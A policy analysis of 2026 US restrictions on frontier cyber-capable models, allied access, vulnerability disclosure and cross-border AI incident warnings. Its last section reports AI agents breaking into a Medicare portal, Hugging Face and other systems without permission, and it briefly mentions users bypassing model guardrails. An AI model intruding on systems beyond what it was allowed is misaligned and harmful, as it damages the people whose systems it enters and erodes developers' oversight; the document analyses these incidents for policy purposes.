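At the summit on 17 June, the French president Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he forcefully urged the United States not to keep the technology to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if their products could suddenly be switched off. He wanted the allies' security agencies to agree on access among themselves, and promised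 more money for French AI in case they could not. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he also explored releasing the strongest models through "trusted partners". The AI executives at the summit proposed a coalition of their own.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that officials were still wary of releasing the technology broadly, even with safeguards. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

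Allied defenders had to wait longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners. Subscribers in Greece could use Fable 5 on 1 July, but the EU did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA, which is based there, had Mythos 5.

### Washington's case and its critics

The administration said little in public about its reasons. It reportedly changed its mind because unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models and users could sometimes get round the guardrails of public models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

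There is a reasonable case for restricting access to Fable 5. The model had been open to the public for three days when officials received a report of a flaw in its safeguards, and they could not be sure how much a determined attacker might exploit it. They could restore access later if they were wrong, but nobody could undo a large attack. They also had some experience of what the underlying technology could do. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems within hours during a government test.

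The pressure also seems to have produced results. Within 18 days Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these promises extended work already under way, so the directive was not the only cause.

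Washington's case is weakest in its choice to restrict access by nationality. An American criminal could exploit a hole in Fable 5's safeguards as easily as a foreign one. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted organisations. If strangers were getting into restricted accounts, checking those accounts would have been a more direct remedy than a broad ban that included a German power company. Anthropic described no exception for allied governments, even though AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

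Anthropic argued that every model on the market has safeguards that someone can partly bypass, and that applying the same standard to all of them would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic is not neutral, but it says the Commerce Department's own testing center examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department approved of safeguards that another part had treated as grounds for a ban.

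The process also drew criticism. Ten days before the directive, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Critics thought the directive amounted to mandatory licensing anyway, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the directive reflected a security judgement or a grudge. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, compared the episode to a "pickup game" in which the government and industry made up the rules as they played. She wants a permanent centre where officials and companies can share classified information about threats.

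On the public evidence, a brief suspension of Fable 5 for all users while testers examined the report would have been defensible. Excluding vetted allied defenders from Mythos 5 is much harder to justify. The government may have had secret evidence that would change this assessment, but it has not told the public of any, and whether it told its allies is unclear.

### From the Ankara summit to NATO's work with OpenAI

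The dispute was still recent when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc, drawing on Politico's reporting, described European governments demanding access to the strongest models while building their own defence AI. She expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. That is perhaps unsurprising, since NATO had no models to share and most of its members wanted something from the same government. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that if allies moved first, they could use every capability available to their adversaries.

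American agencies were testing Mythos for espionage as well as defence, which gives Washington a possible reason for caution that it would be unlikely to mention. A spy service that enters foreign networks through an unknown flaw loses that access once an allied defender finds the flaw and gets it fixed. No public evidence shows that this affected the June decision, but it would make some American officials less keen than their European counterparts to share the model.

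Over the summer the companies widened access. In August Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to more defenders. It also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The news digest NeuronFeed reported that OpenAI had formed new access partnerships that month in Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, and with EU institutions. OpenAI later confirmed it had given access to ENISA and to the French, German and Polish agencies.

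By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It had waited about three months after the EU's agreement with Anthropic, though it is unclear how much of the delay the directive caused. That same month AISI did not get its usual early access to Mythos 5.1, a new Anthropic model. This roughly reversed the positions Britain and the EU had held in April, at least for a few weeks.

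On 17 November OpenAI announced that it was working with the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's shared networks. The agency gets models and tools from Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme, to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. NATO has clearly gone beyond a small trial. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's peak use at 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 3,000 attempts at AISI's simulated corporate network at the full limit of 100 million tokens each.

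Dylan Browne, the agency's director-general, said that such models find flaws faster and detect new threats at machine speed, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. NATO can afford them, since one of its officials reportedly said its annual cyber defence spending had grown tenfold, from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars (the figure is second-hand, from UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*). But the American government keeps its power over exports even when NATO has a contract with an American company, so it could presumably interrupt this service as it interrupted Anthropic's.

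### When sharing pays

A government deciding whether to let an ally use a model has to compare the attacks that the ally's defenders would prevent with the danger that the model reaches a rival. Let B be the damage avoided and r the added chance of a leak. Let c be the monthly cost of a rival having the model, and T the number of months of lead that a leak would destroy. Sharing pays if

B > r × c × T

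Suppose, for illustration, that sharing would avoid $2 billion of damage but add 2 percentage points to the chance of a leak, and that a rival with the model would cause $10 billion of harm a month. The expected cost of sharing is then $200 million (2% of $10 billion) for each month of lead that a leak would erase, so sharing is worthwhile if T, the number of months erased, is under 10.

Published estimates of the lead fall on both sides of the break-even point. The Council on Foreign Relations article puts China's best models three to eight months behind America's, which gives an expected cost of $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion and favours sharing. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At 12 months the expected cost is $2.4 billion, which is too high to justify sharing.

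| Change to the example | Sharing pays if the lead lost is under |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 months |
| The added chance of a leak is 5% | 4 months |
| Washington counts only a quarter of the damage avoided | 2.5 months |
| Refusing would also cost $500 million in lost trust | 12.5 months |

The third row may explain much of the argument between Washington and its allies. Most of the damage that a French agency prevents would have happened in France, while the United States worries about losing its lead. If Washington counts only a quarter of the benefit but all of the harm, it should refuse access even at the bottom of the three-to-eight-month range, though Paris could reasonably conclude the opposite from the same figures.

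However, Washington would be wrong to count so little, because many repairs benefit Americans too. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. The manufacturer released fixes that anyone with one of those routers can install, and the Polish team confirmed that they would stop attacks it had already observed. ENISA and its sister organisation CERT-EU used several frontier models to review 27 software projects, and the maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. These results, which OpenAI has an obvious interest in publicising, show that allied agencies can find real flaws, but not how much damage the fixes prevented, so any figure for B remains a guess.

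The risk of a leak depends on how many organisations have access and what kind of access they have. Suppose each of Glasswing's roughly 200 members had an independent 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in over a year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. One more member would raise that by about 0.08 percentage points. If a leak caused $10 billion of damage for each month of a 10-month lead, the new member would need to prevent only about $82 million of damage to justify admitting it. Adding about 25 members would raise the risk by 2 points, and adding 200 would bring it to 33%, so admissions that are each sensible on their own can add up to a considerable risk.

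A stolen password is also much less serious than stolen weights. If an intruder uses a member's account and the developer notices after a month, the rival has gained one month's use of the model. In the example, that lowers the expected cost to $200 million, whatever the size of the American lead. The full value of T applies only if the weights are stolen, and organisations with restricted access never receive them. This is probably the best argument for giving allies access through the developers' own servers, provided the developers watch the accounts closely.

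The formula also treats c as fixed, but c depends partly on the decision to share. A rival with a powerful model can do less harm if defenders have already repaired the flaws the model would find. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues similarly for giving the models to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users also get access, because China will eventually have its own equivalent.

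Lost trust is the omitted factor that is hardest to estimate in dollars. If refusing an ally has its own cost, that cost belongs on the same side as B, and in the table an extra $500 million moves the limit from 10 months to 12.5. Macron's promise of more money for French AI and Carney's call to diversify suggest that the cost is real. The German Marshall Fund adds that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so customers who leave American suppliers have an alternative. But it also found that years of joint operations had kept trust strong between European and American cyber specialists. Although allies complained about depending on American models, ENISA started using Mythos 5 within three months of the directive, and NATO publicly embraced OpenAI within six.

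Unreliable access also reduces the benefit of sharing. An agency that may lose its model at short notice has to keep a backup tool and staff who know how to use it, and it will hesitate to build its routine work around the better model. In the example, if uncertainty about access cut B from $2 billion to $1 billion, the limit on T would fall to 5 months. Washington's unpredictability can therefore make sharing look less worthwhile.

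### Britain and the McMahon Act

Eighty years earlier, Washington had cut off a close ally from a technology the two countries had developed together. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to pool their work on the atomic bomb, and British scientists joined the project at Los Alamos. The following year, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to continue after the war. Then in August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. It barred Americans from passing information about nuclear weapons to any foreign country and made no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress had not known of the wartime promises.

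Congress had some reason to worry about leaks through allies. While it was debating the bill, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Canada. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviets at Los Alamos, which damaged talks about renewing cooperation. But the act could not undo earlier leaks. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, while Britain, working largely on its own, did not test one until October 1952.

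Cooperation returned once Britain had more to offer. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik that year made Washington keener to pool scientific work with its allies. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow closer sharing with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. This history gives governments in Paris or Ottawa some reason to think that the way to get American technology is to become less dependent on it, although the Soviet threat mattered as well as the British bomb.

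The comparison with 2026 has serious limits. Congress wrote the nuclear ban into law, and Britain waited twelve years for full cooperation, whereas the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Britain also kept what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos, which they used to build a bomb at home. An agency that loses access to a hosted model still knows about the flaws it found, but using the model will have taught it almost nothing about how to make one.

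An ally would also find it harder to repeat Britain's achievement because AI models become obsolete faster than atomic bombs did. A bomb that worked in 1952 was still a formidable weapon years later, but a model that took six years to match Mythos 5 would be obsolete well before it was finished. Middle powers might do better to adapt open-weight models, which trail the frontier by months, and to keep a second supplier for the most important work.

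The case for sharing is in one respect stronger now than it was in 1946, when keeping the bomb from Britain did little direct harm to American cities. Withholding a cyber model from British or German defenders leaves flaws unfixed in software that American hospitals and power companies may also be running.

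## Finding and fixing software flaws across borders

Finding a software flaw with an AI model does not protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. In 2026, the number of newly found flaws grew much faster than that of fixes, and governments still disagree about who should be told about a flaw before it is fixed.

### The path of one flaw

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. By May 2026 Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a flaw in it that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. A criminal could have run a fake bank site that looked genuine to its visitors.

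Anthropic could search wolfSSL without permission because the code is public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has permission to examine it. Normally Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and reports it privately to the maintainers. American law places no general duty on the finder to tell the government.

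The flaw also needs an identifier that everyone shares. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a public catalogue, gives each flaw a number, in this case CVE-2026-5194. CERT-EU's *CVE* explains that MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue and relies on a network of numbering authorities to assign the numbers. Many of these authorities are software makers. They can reserve a number early and leave the public entry empty until a fix is ready.

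By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. When Anthropic described the wolfSSL flaw on 22 May, the maintainers had already patched it, but Anthropic was still withholding its full technical analysis. Installing a patch can take much longer because a library like wolfSSL sits inside other products, and each device maker has to build the new version into its own software before customers can install the update.

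| Step | Who acts | Which governments learn of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher, company or agency | None, unless the finder works for one or chooses to tell it |
| Private report | The finder and the maintainers | China's, if a company under its reporting rule learns of the flaw |
| CVE number | A numbering authority | Usually none, since the entry can stay empty |
| Fix | The maintainers | Any that watches changes to open-source code |
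| Publication | The maintainers and the finder | All of them at once |
| Installation | Device makers and users | Each can check its own networks |

If attackers are already using the flaw, European authorities must also hear of it, within 24 hours of the maker finding out.

### Less time to patch

Attackers were getting faster before Mythos existed. Google's threat researchers found that the average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it repairs fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at minus 7 days for the latest year, meaning attacks began on average a week before the patch.

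In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) instead measures time to exploitation from the publication of the CVE entry. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws. Among flaws that attackers are known to have used, the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, so there is no sign yet of a surge in zero-days.

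A fix can help an attacker, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which lines changed. In open-source projects, the change is often visible before users have a release to install. Working out an exploit from those lines used to take a skilled person, but frontier models can now do much of it, so waiting 45 days to publish the details protects users less than it once did. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days.

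### What developers claim and what outsiders count

The fullest figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

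By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. However, Anthropic engaged those firms, and the confirmed count includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. More than 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. The models also overrate severity. In May, reviewers found that only 62% of the flaws Mythos Preview had rated high or critical deserved that rating.

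The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has since published more, including a hash for each finding, a short digital fingerprint of the details that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered them. The hash doesn't prove that an unpublished flaw is real, and it can't confirm when Anthropic found the flaw because the dates come from the company's own records. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also discloses that three totals fell in November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

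Outside counts are much smaller. Garrity found 1,061 published flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Only 126 of Anthropic's findings had become published CVEs, and attackers had used one of them, in the blogging software Ghost. Garrity concluded that the danger was real but overhyped. His complaint that Anthropic had stopped updating its ledger is out of date. His exploitation figures may prove too low, since attacks often come to light months after a flaw is published.

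The total number of CVEs has jumped. Epoch AI (2026) counted more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity entries from 21 large software organisations in June as in the busiest month before Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports more than 67,000 CVEs of all kinds by 18 September, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year. AI probably explains much of the recent jump, but Epoch notes that people may also be looking harder. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates an earlier acceleration to October 2022.

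### How a backlog builds

Suppose a project receives 40 valid reports a week and its maintainers can fix 25. The backlog grows by 15 a week, so after 12 weeks the project has 180 open flaws. If the maintainers handle reports in order of arrival, a flaw reported that week waits about seven weeks (180 ÷ 25) before they reach it.

| Fixes per week | Open flaws after 12 weeks | Wait for a new report |
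|---|---|---|
| 25 | 180 | 7.2 weeks |
| 30 | 120 | 4 weeks |
| 35 | 60 | 1.7 weeks |
| 40 | 0 | None |

If maintainers fix 25 flaws a week, the wait before they start on a new one passes 90 days after about 21 weeks. From then on, a finder who kept strictly to the usual 90-day deadline would publish each new flaw before the maintainers had started on it.

Anthropic's own figures show a wider gap than the example. Between May and November, its reports to maintainers grew by about 149 a week and known patches by about 23. The comparison is rough, since some reports will prove false and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But maintainers are struggling, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that some had asked it to slow down. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report the candidates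 it then had. The backlog has since grown, and at the average pace between May and November, reporting the remaining candidates would take about four years, though many would be rejected on review.

Finding more flaws can therefore leave users worse off. In the example, a serious flaw that the maintainers could once have fixed within days now waits seven weeks behind less important ones. Meanwhile, the report is stored in several inboxes and databases that an intruder might read.

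Sorting reports by severity would help more than searching less, because the flaws exist anyway and attackers will soon have models good enough to find them. If only ten of the 40 weekly reports are serious, maintainers who can fix 25 flaws a week can fix all ten, provided that someone can identify them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the American government act as a clearinghouse that ranks flaws and steers repair work. That would save maintainers a lot of effort, though foreign governments might not like Washington holding a list of the worst unfixed flaws in software they use.

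### Paying for repairs

Companies fix their own code much faster than the many open-source maintainers who volunteer in their spare time. Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's corporate customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Paying people to fix these flaws would cost little by the standards of national security. If a paid engineer can fix two flaws a week and costs $200,000 a year, closing the gap between Anthropic's 149 weekly reports and 23 weekly patches would take 63 engineers and $12.6 million a year. The true cost could be several times higher, since difficult flaws take weeks to fix and other companies are sending reports too. Anthropic gave $4 million at the launch of Glasswing, with $2.5 million going to two open-source security projects and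 $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. AI companies also offer free use of their models, which can speed up repair but also makes finding flaws cheaper.

Governments are tempted to let one another pay for finding and fixing software flaws. A common fund would spread the cost and could direct money to the code that members depend on most, wherever its maintainers live. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays for open-source maintenance on a national scale. By contrast, the US administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

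Funding cannot immediately produce experienced maintainers, because newcomers need time to learn the code and projects have good reason to be careful about strangers offering help. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux, in order to plant a back door. A fund would probably do best to start by paying existing maintainers.

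### Spectre, Meltdown and who hears first

In June 2017 a Google researcher told Intel, AMD and Arm about design flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, in their processors. The flaws affected most of the world's computers and could let a malicious program read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. The companies did not tell the public for seven months while they prepared fixes. The news leaked in January 2018, a few days before the planned announcement.

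Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned a small group of customers in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the American government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel said that it had meant to brief officials before the announcement, but that news of the flaws leaked before it could.

Intel had a practical reason to tell Lenovo and Alibaba before the Department of Homeland Security. Lenovo sells computers and Alibaba runs a huge cloud service, so both had to prepare fixes, whereas the department did not. Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. But the department had federal networks to protect, and seven months was a long time for it to know less than two companies that Beijing could pressure. No public evidence shows that either company passed the information to the Chinese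 government.

AI developers now make the same choice far more often. Anthropic alone has reported more than 4,400 findings for which it knows of no patch. A government whose hospitals depend on the affected software usually has no right to see any of these findings.

### The week the CVE programme nearly lost its funding

The CVE programme is used worldwide, but the American government pays for it. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months.

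Companies use CVE numbers to match the warnings they receive with the software they run. Losing the CVE programme would not have stopped anyone from finding or fixing flaws, but if two databases gave the same flaw different names, a hospital might patch it twice or miss it altogether.

The scare produced alternatives within days. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports plans for a non-profit to take over MITRE's work, and a decentralised numbering system from Luxembourg's computer emergency centre. In May 2025 ENISA opened a European vulnerability database that also lists CVE numbers. This is a sensible backup because Europeans get a copy they control and can still use the shared CVE numbers.

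The CVE programme is no longer in immediate danger. CISA and MITRE have renegotiated its contract to remove the looming expiry date, according to Brumfield (2026) in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. Brumfield's unnamed sources say the money now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. But according to daily.dev's summary of the article, even members of the programme's board cannot see clearly what the contract contains.

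Congress may write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, described a plan in June to do this through the annual defence bill. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, reported that by August officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting. A law would make the funding safer, but it would also tie a global service more closely to one government. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement by an industry group, treats that dependence as a reason for more international cooperation. Contributions from other governments, in return for a say in how the programme runs, would reduce that dependence at modest cost.

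### European and Chinese reporting rules

Two large jurisdictions now require software makers to report flaws to the state, on very different terms.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting since | 11 September 2026 | 1 September 2021 |
| Trigger | The maker learns that attackers are using the flaw | The maker learns that the flaw exists |
| Deadline | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix | Two days |
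| Recipient | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry, which shares reports with the police ministry and the national response team |
| Sharing | Normally passed to other EU countries where the product is on sale | Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker |

The most important difference is what triggers a report. If Garrity's 1.3% is a fair guide, few AI-found flaws will ever be reported to European authorities under the Act, and attackers will already know about those that are. The Chinese ministry, however, learns of flaws that nobody has exploited, often before a patch exists, and these are the most valuable to a spy service.

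Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. The evidence is circumstantial because outsiders cannot trace a particular attack to a particular report. Beijing almost certainly wants early notice of flaws. In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used worldwide, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

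The rule makes it harder to include Chinese companies in coordinated disclosure. If Intel repeated its 2017 warning today, Lenovo and Alibaba might have to tell the ministry within two days about any of their own products that the flaws affected. Leaving the two companies out would keep the flaws secret longer, but their customers, many of them outside China, would get fixes late.

European lawmakers faced a milder version of the same objection. In 2023 more than 50 security experts warned that the draft Act would create a tempting store of unpatched flaws, and asked the EU to ban agencies from using the reports for spying. The final law reduces the risk somewhat by letting the first recipient delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, but ENISA still has to protect a collection that intelligence services would like to read.

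### The flaws governments keep

Western governments also keep some software flaws secret to keep the access those flaws give them. A spy service can use a flaw in a foreign army's phones or routers for years, and police use flaws to get into suspects' devices.

The United States decides case by case whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. Representatives of intelligence, defence, commerce and other departments weigh how widely Americans use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it would be for intelligence. The government says it prefers disclosure. Its report on 2023 gives the number of flaws disclosed that year, 39, but not the number kept secret. Britain, Canada and Australia have published similar policies.

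The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft after learning that the exploit had been stolen, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that spread to about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Britain bears part of the blame, because the hospitals had two months to install the patch. But they would have had years if the NSA had told Microsoft sooner, and Britain's health service had no say in that decision.

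AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret. In 2017 RAND researchers studied a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of them within a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25%. If better models tripled the annual rate, the five-year chance would be about 61%. The same models make it easier for a spy service to replace a flaw it discloses. Both changes should favour disclosure, although agencies may instead use more flaws, and use them faster.

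Allies decide what to do about software flaws without knowing which ones the others hold. If a German agency reports an unpatched flaw to Washington, it cannot check whether the Americans will help fix the flaw or exploit it first. An American agency has the same worry about its partners. Two allies may even be exploiting the same flaw while both leave their own hospitals exposed. Allies could remove one source of suspicion by promising to share flaws they receive from each other for repair only with the software's maker and with defenders. Such a promise would be hard to check, but the spy services would give up little, since they could still keep the flaws they had found themselves.

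## Warning other governments of AI incidents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney in October and told a parliamentary inquiry that the response was "not good enough".

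The Australian government also lost time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's email about a "security vulnerability" arrived at 2:42 am in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. After the weekend they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and, on 15 September, took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. A ministerial aide had suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

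Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to learn more of the facts, and that it now thinks it is better to give a warning with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A government in that position depends on a foreign company to check its own records and disclose the breach.

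The government also ordered a rapid review by its own agencies, which produced 18 recommendations on 10 November. One was that ministers consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 but did not publish the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the regulator "rapidly". The legislation is due in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to do so.

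### What a 72-hour rule would have changed

European privacy law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data once they know about it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If Australia had applied the same limit to AI incidents, the company would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

The table counts days by Australian dates, on which the breach happened early on 19 June. The last two columns add further hypothetical improvements.

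| Stage | What happened | 72-hour rule | Plus one-day limit inside government | Plus detection within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI recorded it | 54 days | 54 days | 54 days | 1 day |
| Record until OpenAI's email | 29 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days | 9 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 92 days | 66 days | 58 days | 5 days |

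The 72-hour rule alone would have cut the delay by 28%. If Services Australia had still taken five days to act, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August instead of 15 September. Anyone else who found the flaw in those extra weeks could have exploited it.

How much time a reporting deadline saves depends on when the clock starts. If the law had let OpenAI wait until it had established the facts, the company could have argued that it met the deadline on 10 September. A useful rule would start the clock when an employee first records a probable intrusion and let the company correct its report later.

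A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old training and test runs. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. This allowed OpenAI to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Reporting laws should probably require this kind of monitoring too, because a company that never checks its agents would have nothing to report.

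### Incidents at other organisations

The review that turned up the Medicare breach followed a much larger incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. The matter stayed commercial because both companies were American. If the victim had been a Chinese cloud company, the Chinese government would have had several days to wonder whether American intelligence was behind the attack.

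Like OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had such incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents involving agents that AISI disclosed in August are more awkward diplomatically because AISI is part of the British government. If an agent in one of its tests had broken into a foreign ministry's network, Britain would have had to explain that a government body had launched the agent but had not ordered the intrusion.

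By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more incidents.

### What a warning protocol must settle

Governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident. A threshold based on harm would probably have excluded the Medicare breach, which Services Australia rated as low impact, but one based on conduct would have included it because the agent got into a government system without permission. The rule also needs to cover failed attempts, such as the agent's attempt to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to Medicare. Yet when the government announced the breach in September, the deputy prime minister described the contact with that institute and two state bodies as "entirely normal", according to Information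 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Companies could tell a system's owner about any unauthorised access, and also tell the owner's government if the system is public or critical. They could report failed attempts in monthly batches, unless an attempt was still going on or revealed a dangerous flaw, because reporting each one separately would overwhelm a foreign government's staff with trivial warnings.

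The developer usually knows first, so it has to give the first warning. It could warn the affected country directly or go through its own government. If an American developer takes 72 hours to tell Washington, Washington takes 24 hours to pass on the warning, and the recipient takes another 24 to find the right agency, the victim waits five days. Warning both governments at once would save at least a day. Washington might still want to see a warning before it goes to a rival, because the details could expose an American network or an unpatched flaw.

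OpenAI's email reached the agency that ran the hacked portal but not the officials responsible for national cyber security. Kwon said his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. The mistake was understandable, since nobody had told them whom else to contact. Each government would need to name one office that takes warnings at any hour and can alert the right officials immediately.

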